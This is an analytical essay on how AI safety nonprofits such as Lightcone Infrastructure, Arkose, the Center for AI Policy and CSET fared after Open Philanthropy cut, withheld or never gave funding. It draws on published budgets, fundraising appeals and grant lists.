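Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs, is the best-documented AI safety group to have lost Open Philanthropy's money and kept operating. It maintains LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. It also owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. Lightcone has published its spending, how close it came to running out of cash, and the amount below which it would close. There is much less evidence about other groups.

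### Open Philanthropy leaves in two steps

In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years for Lightcone's general support. In 2023 it recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Of that, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and Open Philanthropy called the other $370,000 an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work. The yearly average fell from $2.25 million to about $1.5 million. In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding the rationality community, and LessWrong lost its support too.

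The 2024 decision doesn't explain the exit grant, which Open Philanthropy made the year before. The grant page gives no reason for it, but Open Philanthropy's staff may have doubted the value of Lightcone's other projects.

FTX's Future Fund had also supported Lightcone. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone, which eventually returned about half of what the fund had given it. During 2023, Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million, though some of the earlier spending had gone into renovating Lighthaven and would have stopped anyway. Lightcone was already much smaller when Good Ventures dropped LessWrong, so that decision does not explain the whole decline.

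### Who paid instead?

Two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023. By late 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, which would cover less than a month of the spending it relied on donors to fund. It wanted $3 million for the next year, partly because it had postponed one of its annual $1 million interest payments on Lighthaven and now had to make two.

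Lightcone Infrastructure says that fundraiser raised just over $2 million. In mid-2025, grants from SFF and from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects, let Lightcone make the late payment. Otherwise it would have borrowed about $1 million against a neighboring property it owns, on terms Habryka thought were pretty bad.

| Part of Lightcone | Amount donors had to cover in 2025 |
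|---|---|
| Lighthaven, after $3.2 million in revenue | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| The postponed interest payment | $1.0 million |
| Total | $3.1 million |

Donations matched the $3.1 million almost exactly. That is about twice the yearly value of Open Philanthropy's last grants, so other donors could pay that much. But some of them had supported Lightcone before Open Philanthropy left and might have given a good deal in 2025 anyway. The extra amount they gave because Open Philanthropy left must be smaller than $3.1 million, and nobody has published an estimate. Some of that extra money probably came out of what they would have given to other AI safety groups.

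Tallinn helped Lightcone in more ways than SFF's grant tables show. He provided the mortgage on Lighthaven, including about $3.5 million for renovations, so Lightcone presumably owed him the interest it postponed. He and a company linked to SFF also put up $1.7 million toward the settlement with FTX's estate. In return, he expected to pay only half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

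In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1.311 million for Lightcone, $500,000 of it as a matching pledge. If the deduction applied to the whole amount, Lightcone could collect at most about $656,000. The other half would have covered a third of what Lightcone needed from donors for 2026. Three years on, FTX's collapse was still limiting how much of Open Philanthropy's money Tallinn could replace. Recusals also limited it, because Habryka has many friends among the people SFF recruits, and about half of its recommenders have typically been unable to recommend money for Lightcone.

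Advertising would have covered little of LessWrong's costs. Habryka estimated that the site's roughly 20 million page views a year would bring in about $40,000, while the site costs more than $1 million a year.

Lighthaven's customers might have been a better source. Lightcone has tried to set prices halfway between what an event costs it and the most the organizer would pay. Habryka estimated that customers paying about $3.1 million in 2025 would have paid up to $4.1 million. Charging them the maximum could have raised up to another $1 million, half of what Lightcone normally needs from donors, but some would have gone elsewhere, and others are AI safety groups that would have had to raise the money from their own donors.

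One of those customers was MATS, a research training program that Open Philanthropy also funded. MATS booked Lighthaven for a total of five months in 2025 and accounted for around $1.2 million of its revenue, more than a third. Some of Open Philanthropy's money therefore probably still reached Lightcone as rent. If Open Philanthropy had left the whole field instead of part of it, Lightcone would have lost customers as well as grants, so its survival is evidence only about single removal.

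Lightcone's employees also contributed, by accepting lower pay. Lightcone pays them roughly 70% of what Habryka is confident they could earn in industry, and it has not raised salaries for quite a while. Its 2025 budget included about $1.4 million for six core staff. If that was 70% of their market pay, together they were giving up around $600,000 a year. Habryka describes this as a general policy, so it isn't a result of losing Open Philanthropy, but it did reduce the amount others had to fund.

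### The appeal of December 2025

On December 13, 2025, Lightcone again had less than a month of funding left. Habryka asked for $3 million and explained what would happen if donors gave less.

| Amount raised | What Habryka expected |
|---|---|
| Less than $1.4 million | Close Lightcone, sell Lighthaven and find a home for LessWrong's content |
| $1.4 million | Survive by mortgaging the neighboring property, at a cost of $100,000–120,000 a year in interest and lost income |
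| $2 million | Carry on as before, with one or two new hires |

The amount an organization says it needs to stay open isn't neutral when it appears in a fundraising appeal, because people give more readily when they think their money will prevent a closure. A commenter on the previous year's appeal asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries. Mikhail Samin, who recommends against donating to Lightcone, argues that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends. In the 2025 budget, hosting and software subscriptions came to only $120,000, and most of the rest went to paying people.

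Habryka didn't expect to be willing to run LessWrong on a much smaller budget in the long run, but someone else might have been. If the appeal had failed, Lightcone would have closed, but the archive, and perhaps a more basic version of the site, would have continued. Another critic thinks much of the writing on LessWrong would appear on people's own blogs without the site. Donors who disagree about that may also disagree about how much would have been lost if Lightcone had closed, even if they accept every figure in its accounts.

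Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), a page on the donation platform Every.org, showed $1,457,155 toward a $2 million goal. A later version showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, only about $58,000 above the closure threshold. SFF had promised to add 12.5% to donations (it would have been 25% without the FTX deduction), which would bring the total to about $1.64 million.

The true total was probably higher, since people could also give through other channels. Manifund lists $238,000 raised for Lightcone, including $135,000 from four people who distribute money on other donors' behalf, though some of the $238,000 may belong to a different year. Even if all of it is counted, the known total is below $2 million.

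If the count of 69 supporters is complete, they gave more than $21,000 each on average. A few wealthy people probably gave most of the money, so Lightcone may have replaced one very large donor with a few fairly large ones.

In November 2026, more than two years after Good Ventures announced its exits, Lightcone was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven, according to Lightcone Commons, the site of its new grantmaking platform. But it has had to raise most of a year's money each winter with almost nothing in reserve. If each appeal had an 85% chance of succeeding, the chance of five in a row succeeding would be 44%. With two-year grants from a single foundation and the same odds at each renewal, Lightcone would face only two or three decisions in five years, and its chance of survival would be 72% or 61%, respectively. Having more donors makes a group safer only if they improve the odds of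 each appeal enough to make up for appealing more often.

### Why the reason for leaving matters

When a group closes after a foundation stops funding it, the two plausible explanations are usually that nobody else had the money or that other donors saw the same faults the foundation did. Outsiders can rarely tell which is true, and only the first would mean that a good group had depended on that foundation.

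Lightcone's case is unusually informative because Open Philanthropy's own staff still thought well of its work. Habryka said that Lightcone's former institutional funders all considered it highly cost-effective, and that those that stopped or cut back did so because of political or institutional constraints. Eli Rose, who had been in charge of evaluating Lightcone at Open Philanthropy, commented on the 2024 appeal that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety. Rose also said donors who share Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it among their best options.

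Rose's view rested partly on two surveys in which Open Philanthropy asked people doing promising work what had influenced them. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. From the first survey, Open Philanthropy calculated how much organizations had spent per unit of influence, giving more weight to people whose work it expected to matter more. LessWrong had spent $46, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours $88, and the Center for Applied Rationality $273. In the table Habryka published, only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run program, had spent less per unit than LessWrong, at $9.

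These figures have weaknesses, several of which Rose pointed out. The survey would have missed people whom LessWrong had put off AI safety. An average is also a poor guide to what the next dollar achieves. Rose guessed that the value of extra money falls faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, but called that number very made-up.

Good Ventures dropped the category before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew its support for Lightcone, and Rose wasn't sure what it would have decided. Lightcone might have received a smaller grant, or none, even if Good Ventures had stayed. In that case, Good Ventures' decision mattered less than it seems, though other donors would have faced much the same funding gap.

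Open Philanthropy's reason for leaving may also have affected those other donors. Habryka attributes its absence to its funders' concern for their reputation, which other foundations may share. For example, he didn't expect another grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund because he thought its new leadership would be much more wary of any association with Lightcone. But Rose's comment was a recommendation from inside the organization that had stopped paying, and Habryka quoted it prominently in the next appeal. Hardly any group that loses a grant gets that kind of help. Both effects make Lightcone a less typical case, one by making it harder to raise money and the other by making it easier, and it's hard to say which was larger.

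### Work that stopped and came back

Lightcone Infrastructure survived partly by doing less. It cut back most on building systems for other people's grantmaking, including Lightspeed Grants. It did less of this work in 2025 than in earlier years, and said this was largely because it lacked money for development.

Habryka had said elsewhere that Open Philanthropy's refusal was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed. But Habryka also didn't feel comfortable applying to programs like Lightspeed, because people who build a system for distributing money and then use it to fund themselves invite suspicion. Other funders, apart from SFF, had been less enthusiastic about this work than about Lightcone's other projects, so even a generous donor to Lightcone might not have funded this work.

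This work resumed in summer 2026 as Lightcone Commons, though in December 2025 it would have seemed one of Lightcone's biggest losses. Moskovitz was on the tentative list of funders for the first round, with about $5 million.

That money was for other groups, but Lightcone charges a fee for handling it. According to *Lightcone Commons*, the standard platform fee is 3%, with discounts for large funders. The full fee on a $20 million round would be $600,000, and four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million. That is more than Lightcone needed from donors to keep going in 2026, although running the platform will use up some of it. Moskovitz's share of the first round's fee would be at most $150,000. If he took part as planned, money from the fortune behind Good Ventures was again funding a small part of Lightcone, about two years after Good Ventures left.

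### Arkose finds nobody

Arkose was a young nonprofit that tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers and engineers in AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-on-one calls with 311 of them. It found 179 of these by emailing people who had papers accepted at three leading AI conferences. It then closed for lack of money.

Arkose reported that 78% of these professionals said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback right after the call, so about 126 people said this, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. Nobody knows how the others would have answered, and people who feel more involved just after a friendly conversation may not go on to change jobs. One reader asked whether Arkose had tracked people's careers and publications over time, which would have been much better evidence.

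In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder interested in bringing people into AI safety, and to several smaller ones. It got very little feedback, and often none. Its best guess was that funders worried clumsy outreach might put senior researchers off. One reader thought that Arkose had been doing a good job and that no other organization was doing the same thing.

In its closing notice, Arkose named neither its past donors nor the funders that turned it down. "All of the major funders" would almost certainly include Open Philanthropy, by far the largest, so Open Philanthropy probably declined to fund Arkose in its final year. This doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had ever funded Arkose. If it had, Arkose is an example of a group that lost its donor and found no replacement. Otherwise, Arkose ran out of money from other donors, and Open Philanthropy was one of several funders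 that didn't replace it.

Either way, by the middle of 2025 the probability that Arkose would find replacement funding was close to zero. Any donor who had funded another year could have said, accurately, that Arkose still existed because of them. The funders did not share their reasons. They may have thought the work was poor value, or liked it but had better uses for the money.

### Three groups with money from SFF

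The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for AI Safety, and AI Safety Camp (a program for new researchers) also appear in SFF's 2025 announcement, so all three had at least one willing donor other than Open Philanthropy. It is much less clear that SFF was replacing lost Open Philanthropy money.

The recommendation for MIRI was the largest of the three, at $1,607,000. But $1,392,000 of it was a matching pledge, so MIRI could count on only $215,000, the amount of the advance grant that SFF's speculators had already approved. To collect the rest, MIRI would have had to raise between $348,000 and almost $5.6 million from other donors, depending on the matching rate it chose. SFF offered rates from $4 down to 25 cents for each outside dollar.

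The three people on the Freedom Track accounted for 97% of the money recommended for MIRI. The main track recommended $46,000, but MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was one of that track's six members, and SFF's recusal rules would have kept him from recommending money for his own organization. Other members may have had conflicts too. The small figure is therefore weak evidence that the main track's members thought little of MIRI.

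MIRI was still active. It launched a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025, with a website that Lightcone helped build. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky both agreed to evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons in 2026. But this activity doesn't show that SFF's money replaced Open Philanthropy's, because an organization can live for years on savings or a few large gifts. We would need to know when Open Philanthropy's last grant to MIRI ran out and how much MIRI had in reserve then, and SFF's announcement includes neither.

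SFF's speculators gave the Center for AI Safety $433,911 in advance, but the recommenders later settled on $289,000. The center kept the difference, which was about a quarter of all the money SFF paid out beyond its final recommendations that year. Its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was recommended for $772,000. None of this money depended on matching donations, so it was more useful in an emergency than MIRI's larger but mostly conditional award.

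AI Safety Camp got $200,000, all of it from the Freedom Track, and $110,000 of that was conditional. A program of its size can probably run for a while on the other $90,000. The grant may have replaced another funder's money or paid for something new.

SFF's announcement is evidence that all three groups gained a new donor, but not that they lost an old one. Counting them as organizations that survived the loss of Open Philanthropy's money would make replacing a lost donor look more common than the evidence supports.

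### What did Lightcone have that Arkose lacked?

| Group | Open Philanthropy money lost | Stated reason | Replacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $1.5 million a year | Good Ventures left the category; none given for the earlier exit grant | Individual donors, SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund | Still running in November 2026 |
| Arkose | Unclear whether it had any | Funders gave little or no feedback | None | Closed in 2025 |
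| MIRI | No confirmed figure | None confirmed | $1.6 million recommended by SFF, $1.4 million of it conditional; unclear what it replaced | Active in 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | No confirmed figure | None confirmed | $434,000 from SFF, plus $772,000 recommended for its Action Fund; unclear what they replaced | Active in 2026 |
| AI Safety Camp | No confirmed figure | None confirmed | $200,000 recommended by SFF, $110,000 of it conditional; unclear what it replaced | Active in 2025 |

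Lightcone could ask for donations from a very large number of people who had already benefited from its work. Its website, LessWrong, had around 4 million users in 2025, some of them rich, and several donors said they gave partly because they owed it something. One, who had first learned about AI risk there, gave $10,000 and called that far less than the site had been worth to them. Others gave $3,000 and $5,000 for similar reasons. Arkose, by contrast, had spoken to 311 people. If each of the 126 who reported a benefit had given $1,000, Arkose would have raised $126,000, perhaps enough to employ one person for a year.

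Lightcone also had ways to put off running out of money. It owned a property it could borrow against, it earned more than $3 million a year from events, and its lender let it postpone a large payment. Its team had been building LessWrong since 2017, so donors had years of results to judge. Arkose had about a year and a half of calls to show them. It chose to close rather than change its plans drastically to suit funders who wouldn't say what they wanted.

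This compares one clear survivor with one closure, and the closure may have had nothing to do with losing Open Philanthropy's money. Lightcone had all of these advantages, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Perhaps none did, and donors just thought Lightcone's work was better. Other groups may have lost a grant and shrunk or closed without publishing anything, in which case they would be missing from the table.

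Still, Lightcone might have failed when its fundraiser for 2025 ended nearly $1 million short of its target, with a late interest payment due. A group with the same readers and reputation, but with a bank as its lender and no property to borrow against, might well have closed that spring.

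## What became of AI safety groups that Open Philanthropy did not fund?

Arkose never named the funders that turned it down. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed in the same year and named eight that had rejected it, including Open Philanthropy. From June 2023, CAIP lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws, until it stopped most of its work in May 2025 for lack of money.

### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

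CAIP began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and most of them left soon after it hired its first professionals. By January 2025 it had a team of ten. They had written a model law under which private auditors would check the most advanced AI systems, and a new government office could block a system's release if its audit looked inadequate. In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices.

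CAIP's known backers include Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $288,000 of his money for CAIP, about 18% of a year's budget. CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, says several donors wrote six-figure checks in 2024 after a half-hour video call. Raising a year's pay for a new employee took about an hour of work, while finding the employee took about 80 hours, so Green-Lowe hired as fast as he could find good people.

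In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. In May, Green-Lowe published an appeal saying that CAIP had about $150,000 left, needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, and would close unless it raised more within 30 days. It had already asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the writer Scott Alexander and the grantmaker JueYan Zhang. All had declined or not replied.

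None of the eight funders shared a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some told Green-Lowe that they had more promising opportunities, or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. Green-Lowe doesn't say which funder gave which answer, or who declined first.

Two possible donors had not yet decided whether to fund CAIP. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants to reduce risks from AI, would announce its awards in June, and SFF would probably pay in September or October. Staying open from June through September would have cost CAIP about $530,000. SFF's round was ultimately much larger than planned, and SFF recommended money for two other lobbying groups with the same tax status as CAIP. CAIP may therefore have closed before its most likely funder could help, although another grant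 of $288,000 would have covered only two months of its costs.

Green-Lowe saw no good way to shrink CAIP. Its two lobbyists already covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees, and when CAIP had tried to do without some of its other roles, it lost credibility with congressional offices. Still, it had run with five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, and a staff that size would have cost roughly $800,000 at 2025 salaries. The refusals ended CAIP as a ten-person organization, but we don't know whether donors would have supported a five-person one, because CAIP had about a month left to find out when it made its appeal.

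### Why did the funders refuse?

A former staff member later gave a more mixed account, blaming CAIP's own mistakes as well as its funders. They wrote that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Several people who knew the funding world told the former staff member that CAIP had trouble raising money more because of its own problems than because of any general opposition to lobbying. The former staff member had initially blamed the funders more, but changed their mind somewhat.

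In the same account, the former staff member argues that funders set the bar too high for lobbying groups. Funders worry that a clumsy lobbyist can make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. They also worry that a weak group's meetings may displace a better group's, because politicians have limited time. The former staff member takes the first worry more seriously. As evidence against the second, they point to Representative Bill Foster, who visited CAIP's demonstration day and has since gone to other AI safety events.

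The former staff member very roughly estimates that 2.5% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year, goes to direct lobbying. CAIP alone needed 8% of that amount. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a review of 77 organizations that Rethink Priorities commissioned from Michael Dickens, also found that policy advocacy was neglected. A decent group is more likely to go unfunded when funders neglect its whole category, but that doesn't show that CAIP was a decent group.

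Some of the eight refusals may have had little to do with CAIP's quality. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to such groups. The Long-Term Future Fund appeared never to have funded one. MIRI isn't mainly a grantmaker, and was itself recommended for $54,000 in the SFF round that supported CAIP.

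Commenters on the appeal had other theories. One thought press coverage tying AI safety lobbying to its rich funders might have scared donors off. Another suspected that funders who had invested in AI companies, or had friends who had, were reluctant to support groups that might slow those companies down. That commenter wasn't confident, and acknowledged that Tallinn had invested early in Anthropic and funded CAIP anyway.

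### Did the funders rely on each other's judgment?

Open Philanthropy could easily have kept CAIP open, since the $1.6 million was less than half a percent of the $351 million it committed to AI safety in 2025. But any other funder on the list with that much to spare could have done the same, so being able to afford it doesn't make Open Philanthropy's refusal special.

Open Philanthropy's refusal would matter more than those of the other seven funders if it had influenced them. If the seven decided independently, CAIP would have closed even without Open Philanthropy. But if some of them took the refusal as a sign that CAIP was weak, they might otherwise have funded it. In that case, CAIP would have been better off if Open Philanthropy had not existed, even though it never received Open Philanthropy's money.

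Eight funders could all refuse the same group by coincidence. If each decided independently and turned down 90% of applicants, all eight would refuse a given group 43% of the time. At a 70% refusal rate, that would happen only about 6% of the time, and copying would be a more plausible explanation. Grantmakers in this field refuse most applications, so 90% is probably closer to the actual rate.

The best evidence of deference is what some funders told Green-Lowe about third parties, which means that at least some of them gave weight to other people's opinions. But the third parties could have been former employees, congressional staff or rival lobbyists, and Green-Lowe doesn't claim that they worked for Open Philanthropy. The ease of raising money in 2024 also suggests deference, since a donor who gives $100,000 after a half-hour call is probably relying a good deal on the group's reputation.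 CAIP's good reputation let it hire ten people, whom it still had to pay after that reputation faded.

The eight funders also had close ties. Scott Alexander was one of six main-track recommenders in SFF's 2024 round, and that track directed $185,000 to CAIP. Nobody has published how much of this came from each recommender, so Alexander may have favored CAIP in 2024 or may never have favored it. Longview and Manifund received money in the same round as MIRI. According to SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund had received some of Tallinn's money in 2023. People who share donors and sit on each other's panels will hear the same stories about an applicant.

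However, the former staff member knew of no funder that had dismissed CAIP without doing at least a shallow evaluation of its own. If all eight had heard about the same hiring problems, they could have reached the same conclusion without deferring to anyone. I think the evidence shows that reputation mattered a great deal to CAIP's funding, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy caused its bad reputation.

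At least one donor gave Open Philanthropy's choices limited weight. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated Open Philanthropy's funding of a group as "weak to moderate evidence" and listed CAIP among five top candidates. But CAIP needed $1.6 million a year, which is a lot to raise from individuals who do their own research.

### What Open Philanthropy says about its refusals

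Six months before CAIP's appeal, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy, had tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about why it turns down opportunities. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he wrote that Open Philanthropy declines the vast majority of opportunities it comes across, very often because its staff aren't the right people to take on the work or have other priorities that quarter, not because they think the work is bad. He added that most guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong.

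He also said that most of the AI program's money had gone to training people and to basic research, rather than to campaigns for specific measures, because its staff were unsure how large the risks from AI were, which ones mattered most and what would reduce them. Muehlhauser himself thought frontier AI companies needed substantial regulation, and said that Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly proposed rules the companies opposed.

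This is a reason for caution about groups like CAIP, but Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a different lobbying group of about CAIP's size. It recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation, another nonprofit that does AI advocacy. That is $1.5 million a year, almost exactly what CAIP needed. Green-Lowe regarded this group as better placed than CAIP to work on moderate bills, such as those giving more money to the federal agency that develops voluntary AI standards.

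Muehlhauser's statement also describes a way for Open Philanthropy's judgment to affect other donors' giving even if none of them copied its grant decisions. Its advice to other philanthropists had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. If its staff thought a group was good but unsuitable for Good Ventures, they could recommend it to these donors, and the group might lose little funding from Good Ventures' refusal. If they thought the group was weak, they would presumably not recommend it to any of these donors, and it would miss out on all of their money.

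Muehlhauser said these donors turned down most of the recommendations they got, though groups often ended up with money from at least one of them. A critic argued that Good Ventures still provided 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced and that the other donors usually declined, so most groups that Good Ventures wouldn't fund would get no money. Muehlhauser disputed the 95% figure, especially for his own team's area.

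### Groups that other donors paid for

CAIP closed, but several other campaigning groups have lasted without Open Philanthropy's funding. People sometimes wrongly count other groups among them.

| Group | Open Philanthropy grants | SFF recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | None known; it asked and got nothing | $288,000 in 2024 |
| Encode | None listed when CAIP's former employee checked in 2025 | $50,000 in 2024, $516,000 in 2025 |
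| PauseAI Global | None listed when CAIP's former employee checked in 2025 | $1,497,000 in 2026, including $480,000 from Moskovitz |
| Palisade Research | $1.68 million in 2024, $1.84 million in 2025 | $566,000 in 2023, $586,000 in 2024, $1.13 million in 2025, $1.84 million in 2026 |

Palisade Research studies the ability of AI systems to hack, deceive and persuade. It was also one of the five top candidates in the 2024 donor's post, where an Open Philanthropy employee commented that their organization had recently recommended a grant to Palisade. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support* (2024) dates that grant to June 2024, and its *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* (2025) records a second in May 2025. The two grants total $3.5 million, compared with the $2.3 million that SFF recommended for Palisade from 2023 through 2025.

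The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported Palisade before Open Philanthropy did, so Open Philanthropy probably isn't the reason Palisade exists, though Palisade might not have reached its present size without it. Most of SFF's 2025 recommendation was a matching pledge, so it depended on other donors. SFF's grant list shows that $1.36 million of the $1.84 million for 2026 came from Moskovitz. If he had stopped giving, Palisade would have lost about three-quarters of that year's SFF money as well as its Open Philanthropy funding.

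Encode is a better example of a group that grew with money from other funders. It lobbies for AI legislation and co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the state legislature but didn't become law. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025, ten times as much as in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute also gave it a fairly large grant. But SFF's 2025 support depended almost entirely on the three recommenders on its Freedom Track, who accounted for $504,000, and Encode isn't on SFF's list for 2026.

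PauseAI's call for a halt makes it an unlikely choice for a cautious foundation. It received $20,000 through Lightspeed Grants in 2023 and doesn't appear in SFF's 2024 or 2025 rounds. In 2026, SFF recommended almost $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, about a third of it from Moskovitz. PauseAI US, which the 2024 donor liked, is a separate organization. PauseAI evidently kept going for several years with little institutional money. That is easier for a movement that relies on volunteers than for a lobbying firm with ten salaries to pay.

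A group can thus get Moskovitz's money without a grant from Open Philanthropy, because SFF's recommenders choose where his contribution to their rounds goes. In 2026 they directed $3 million of it to Lightcone Infrastructure, twice the yearly value of Open Philanthropy's last grants to Lightcone. Anyone counting the groups that operate without Moskovitz's money has to check the donor of each grant on SFF's list from 2026 on.

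ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, doesn't appear on SFF's lists for 2024, 2025 or 2026. If it gets no money from Open Philanthropy either, other donors must be paying for it, and it has needed neither of the field's two best-known funders. There seems to be no published refusal for ControlAI, Encode or PauseAI, so outsiders can't tell whether Open Philanthropy rejected them or they never applied.

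### Refusals that leave no record

Groups rarely name the funders that refused them, as Green-Lowe did. Doing so may annoy people the group hopes to ask again, and it tells other donors how many of their colleagues said no, which in CAIP's case was eight. CAIP had a month left and little to lose. Funders publish only the grants they make. SFF's 2026 round drew over 200 applications and its list has about 115 entries, so probably 85 or more unsuccessful applications aren't on it.

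Funders' published grant lists are also incomplete, and some funders say they might leave out grants for political advocacy. The lack of a listed grant is therefore weaker evidence that a funder gave nothing to a lobbying group than that it gave nothing to a research lab.

The reason Open Philanthropy refused a group matters as much as the reason a funder leaves one. A group outside Open Philanthropy's scope may easily attract other donors, while a group that its staff judged weak may get the same judgment from every other donor. A survival rate calculated across both kinds of group would not apply to either.

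The largest gap is the groups that nobody started. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-center work on AI policy, but that years of searching had found only a few good opportunities. By then, Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some of this work. Muehlhauser blamed a shortage of good proposals, while the critic thought Good Ventures' attitude put founders off. The short list of applicants is consistent with both explanations.

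A former CAIP employee has compiled its internal documents for anyone who wants to found a successor, and several people have said they like the idea. If nobody founds one, there will be no grant application or refusal to show whether the likely founders expected funders to reject them or just preferred other jobs.

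## How can the claim be tested for a single organization?

An investigator can test whether an organization exists because of one donor in seven steps.

1. State which claim is meant, and whether the donor is missing from one organization or from the whole field.
2. Date the first money, and find out who had committed anything before it.
3. Find out whether the founders or the funder proposed the organization.
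4. List the donors that could have paid the same sum in the same year.
5. Look for offers that other donors made, declined or withheld.
6. Ask what the founders would otherwise have done.
7. Give a range for the replacement probability, with a deadline.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, is a good test case. It has a known founder and published donor lists, and it is old enough to test both whether it depended on one donor at its founding and whether it has continued to.

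### The claim and the first money

The first claim to test is the founding claim in its single-removal form, that CSET would not have opened if Open Philanthropy had spent its money on other things in 2019.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms a grant of $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year, "to launch" the center, awarded in January 2019. The grant was large even for Open Philanthropy. It made up about half of the just over $110 million that the funder had given to work on AI risks by March 2019, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*.

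Open Philanthropy may have promised the money before the award date. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, said she had spent the previous six to nine months setting up CSET. The interview came out in July 2019, so the work probably began between October 2018 and January 2019. Some of the founding team may have been relying on an informal promise, and an investigator should try to find out when Open Philanthropy made any such promise.

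Wiblin described CSET as set up "in part" with Open Philanthropy's grant, which suggests that others contributed too. Georgetown housed the center, and Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) describes it as part of a new university initiative on technology and society. CSET later thanked the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities for their support. But its public donor lists don't show when each donor first promised money, and there seems to be no evidence that another donor committed before Open Philanthropy did.

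### Who had the idea?

Inside Philanthropy reported that the concept for CSET came from its first director, Jason Matheny. He had previously run the US intelligence community's research agency. Because thePLAN was his, a replacement donor is somewhat more likely. A founder can take a plan to another donor, while a funder's own plan is usually dropped if the funder loses interest.

The Horizon Institute had a closer connection with its first funder. Its founders "originally started the fellowship as consultants to Open Phil," an Open Philanthropy spokesman told Politico in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. This makes it harder to imagine the program starting in the same form without Open Philanthropy, though it doesn't prove that the fellowship was Open Philanthropy's idea.

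Open Philanthropy also had some influence on CSET before the grant. It had paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, and later cited the report in its case for funding CSET. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy as an analyst. Joint removal would take away this earlier help as well as the $55 million.

Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Toner for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, thinks CSET "only exists because of Jason Matheny." In his view, funders weren't thinking about the security risks of China's progress in AI, and only someone they already trusted could have persuaded them. The claim about Open Philanthropy could also be true, since CSET may have needed both Matheny's proposal and Open Philanthropy's money.

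Open Philanthropy's account supports Schneider. It wrote that Matheny's leadership was a substantial part of its case for the grant, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left, and Dewey Murdick, a member of the founding team, was director when CSET announced a larger grant. By then Open Philanthropy had decided to continue its support without Matheny, so he may have been necessary in 2019 but not in 2021.

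### Who else could have paid?

SFF organized about $2 million of grants in 2019, less than a fifth of what CSET was due to receive each year. Tallinn might have given more outside SFF, but SFF could not have replaced the grant.

Larger donors had the money. Inside Philanthropy named Elon Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as donors interested in AI oversight, and reported that the Chronicle of Philanthropy had counted $583 million in gifts to the AI field since 2015. But that total included a good deal of money for expanding AI research at universities. Open Philanthropy thought other funders had mostly neglected the risks, and Schneider remembers the combination of China, technology and security as "an idea funders would laugh at."

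The best public evidence of other donors' willingness to fund CSET is the list in its *Funding Policy*, which groups donors by the size of their gifts. Open Philanthropy is the only one at $10 million or more. Six others gave between $1 million and $10 million each: Hewlett, Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Craig Falls. Together, these six gave at least $6 million and less than $60 million.

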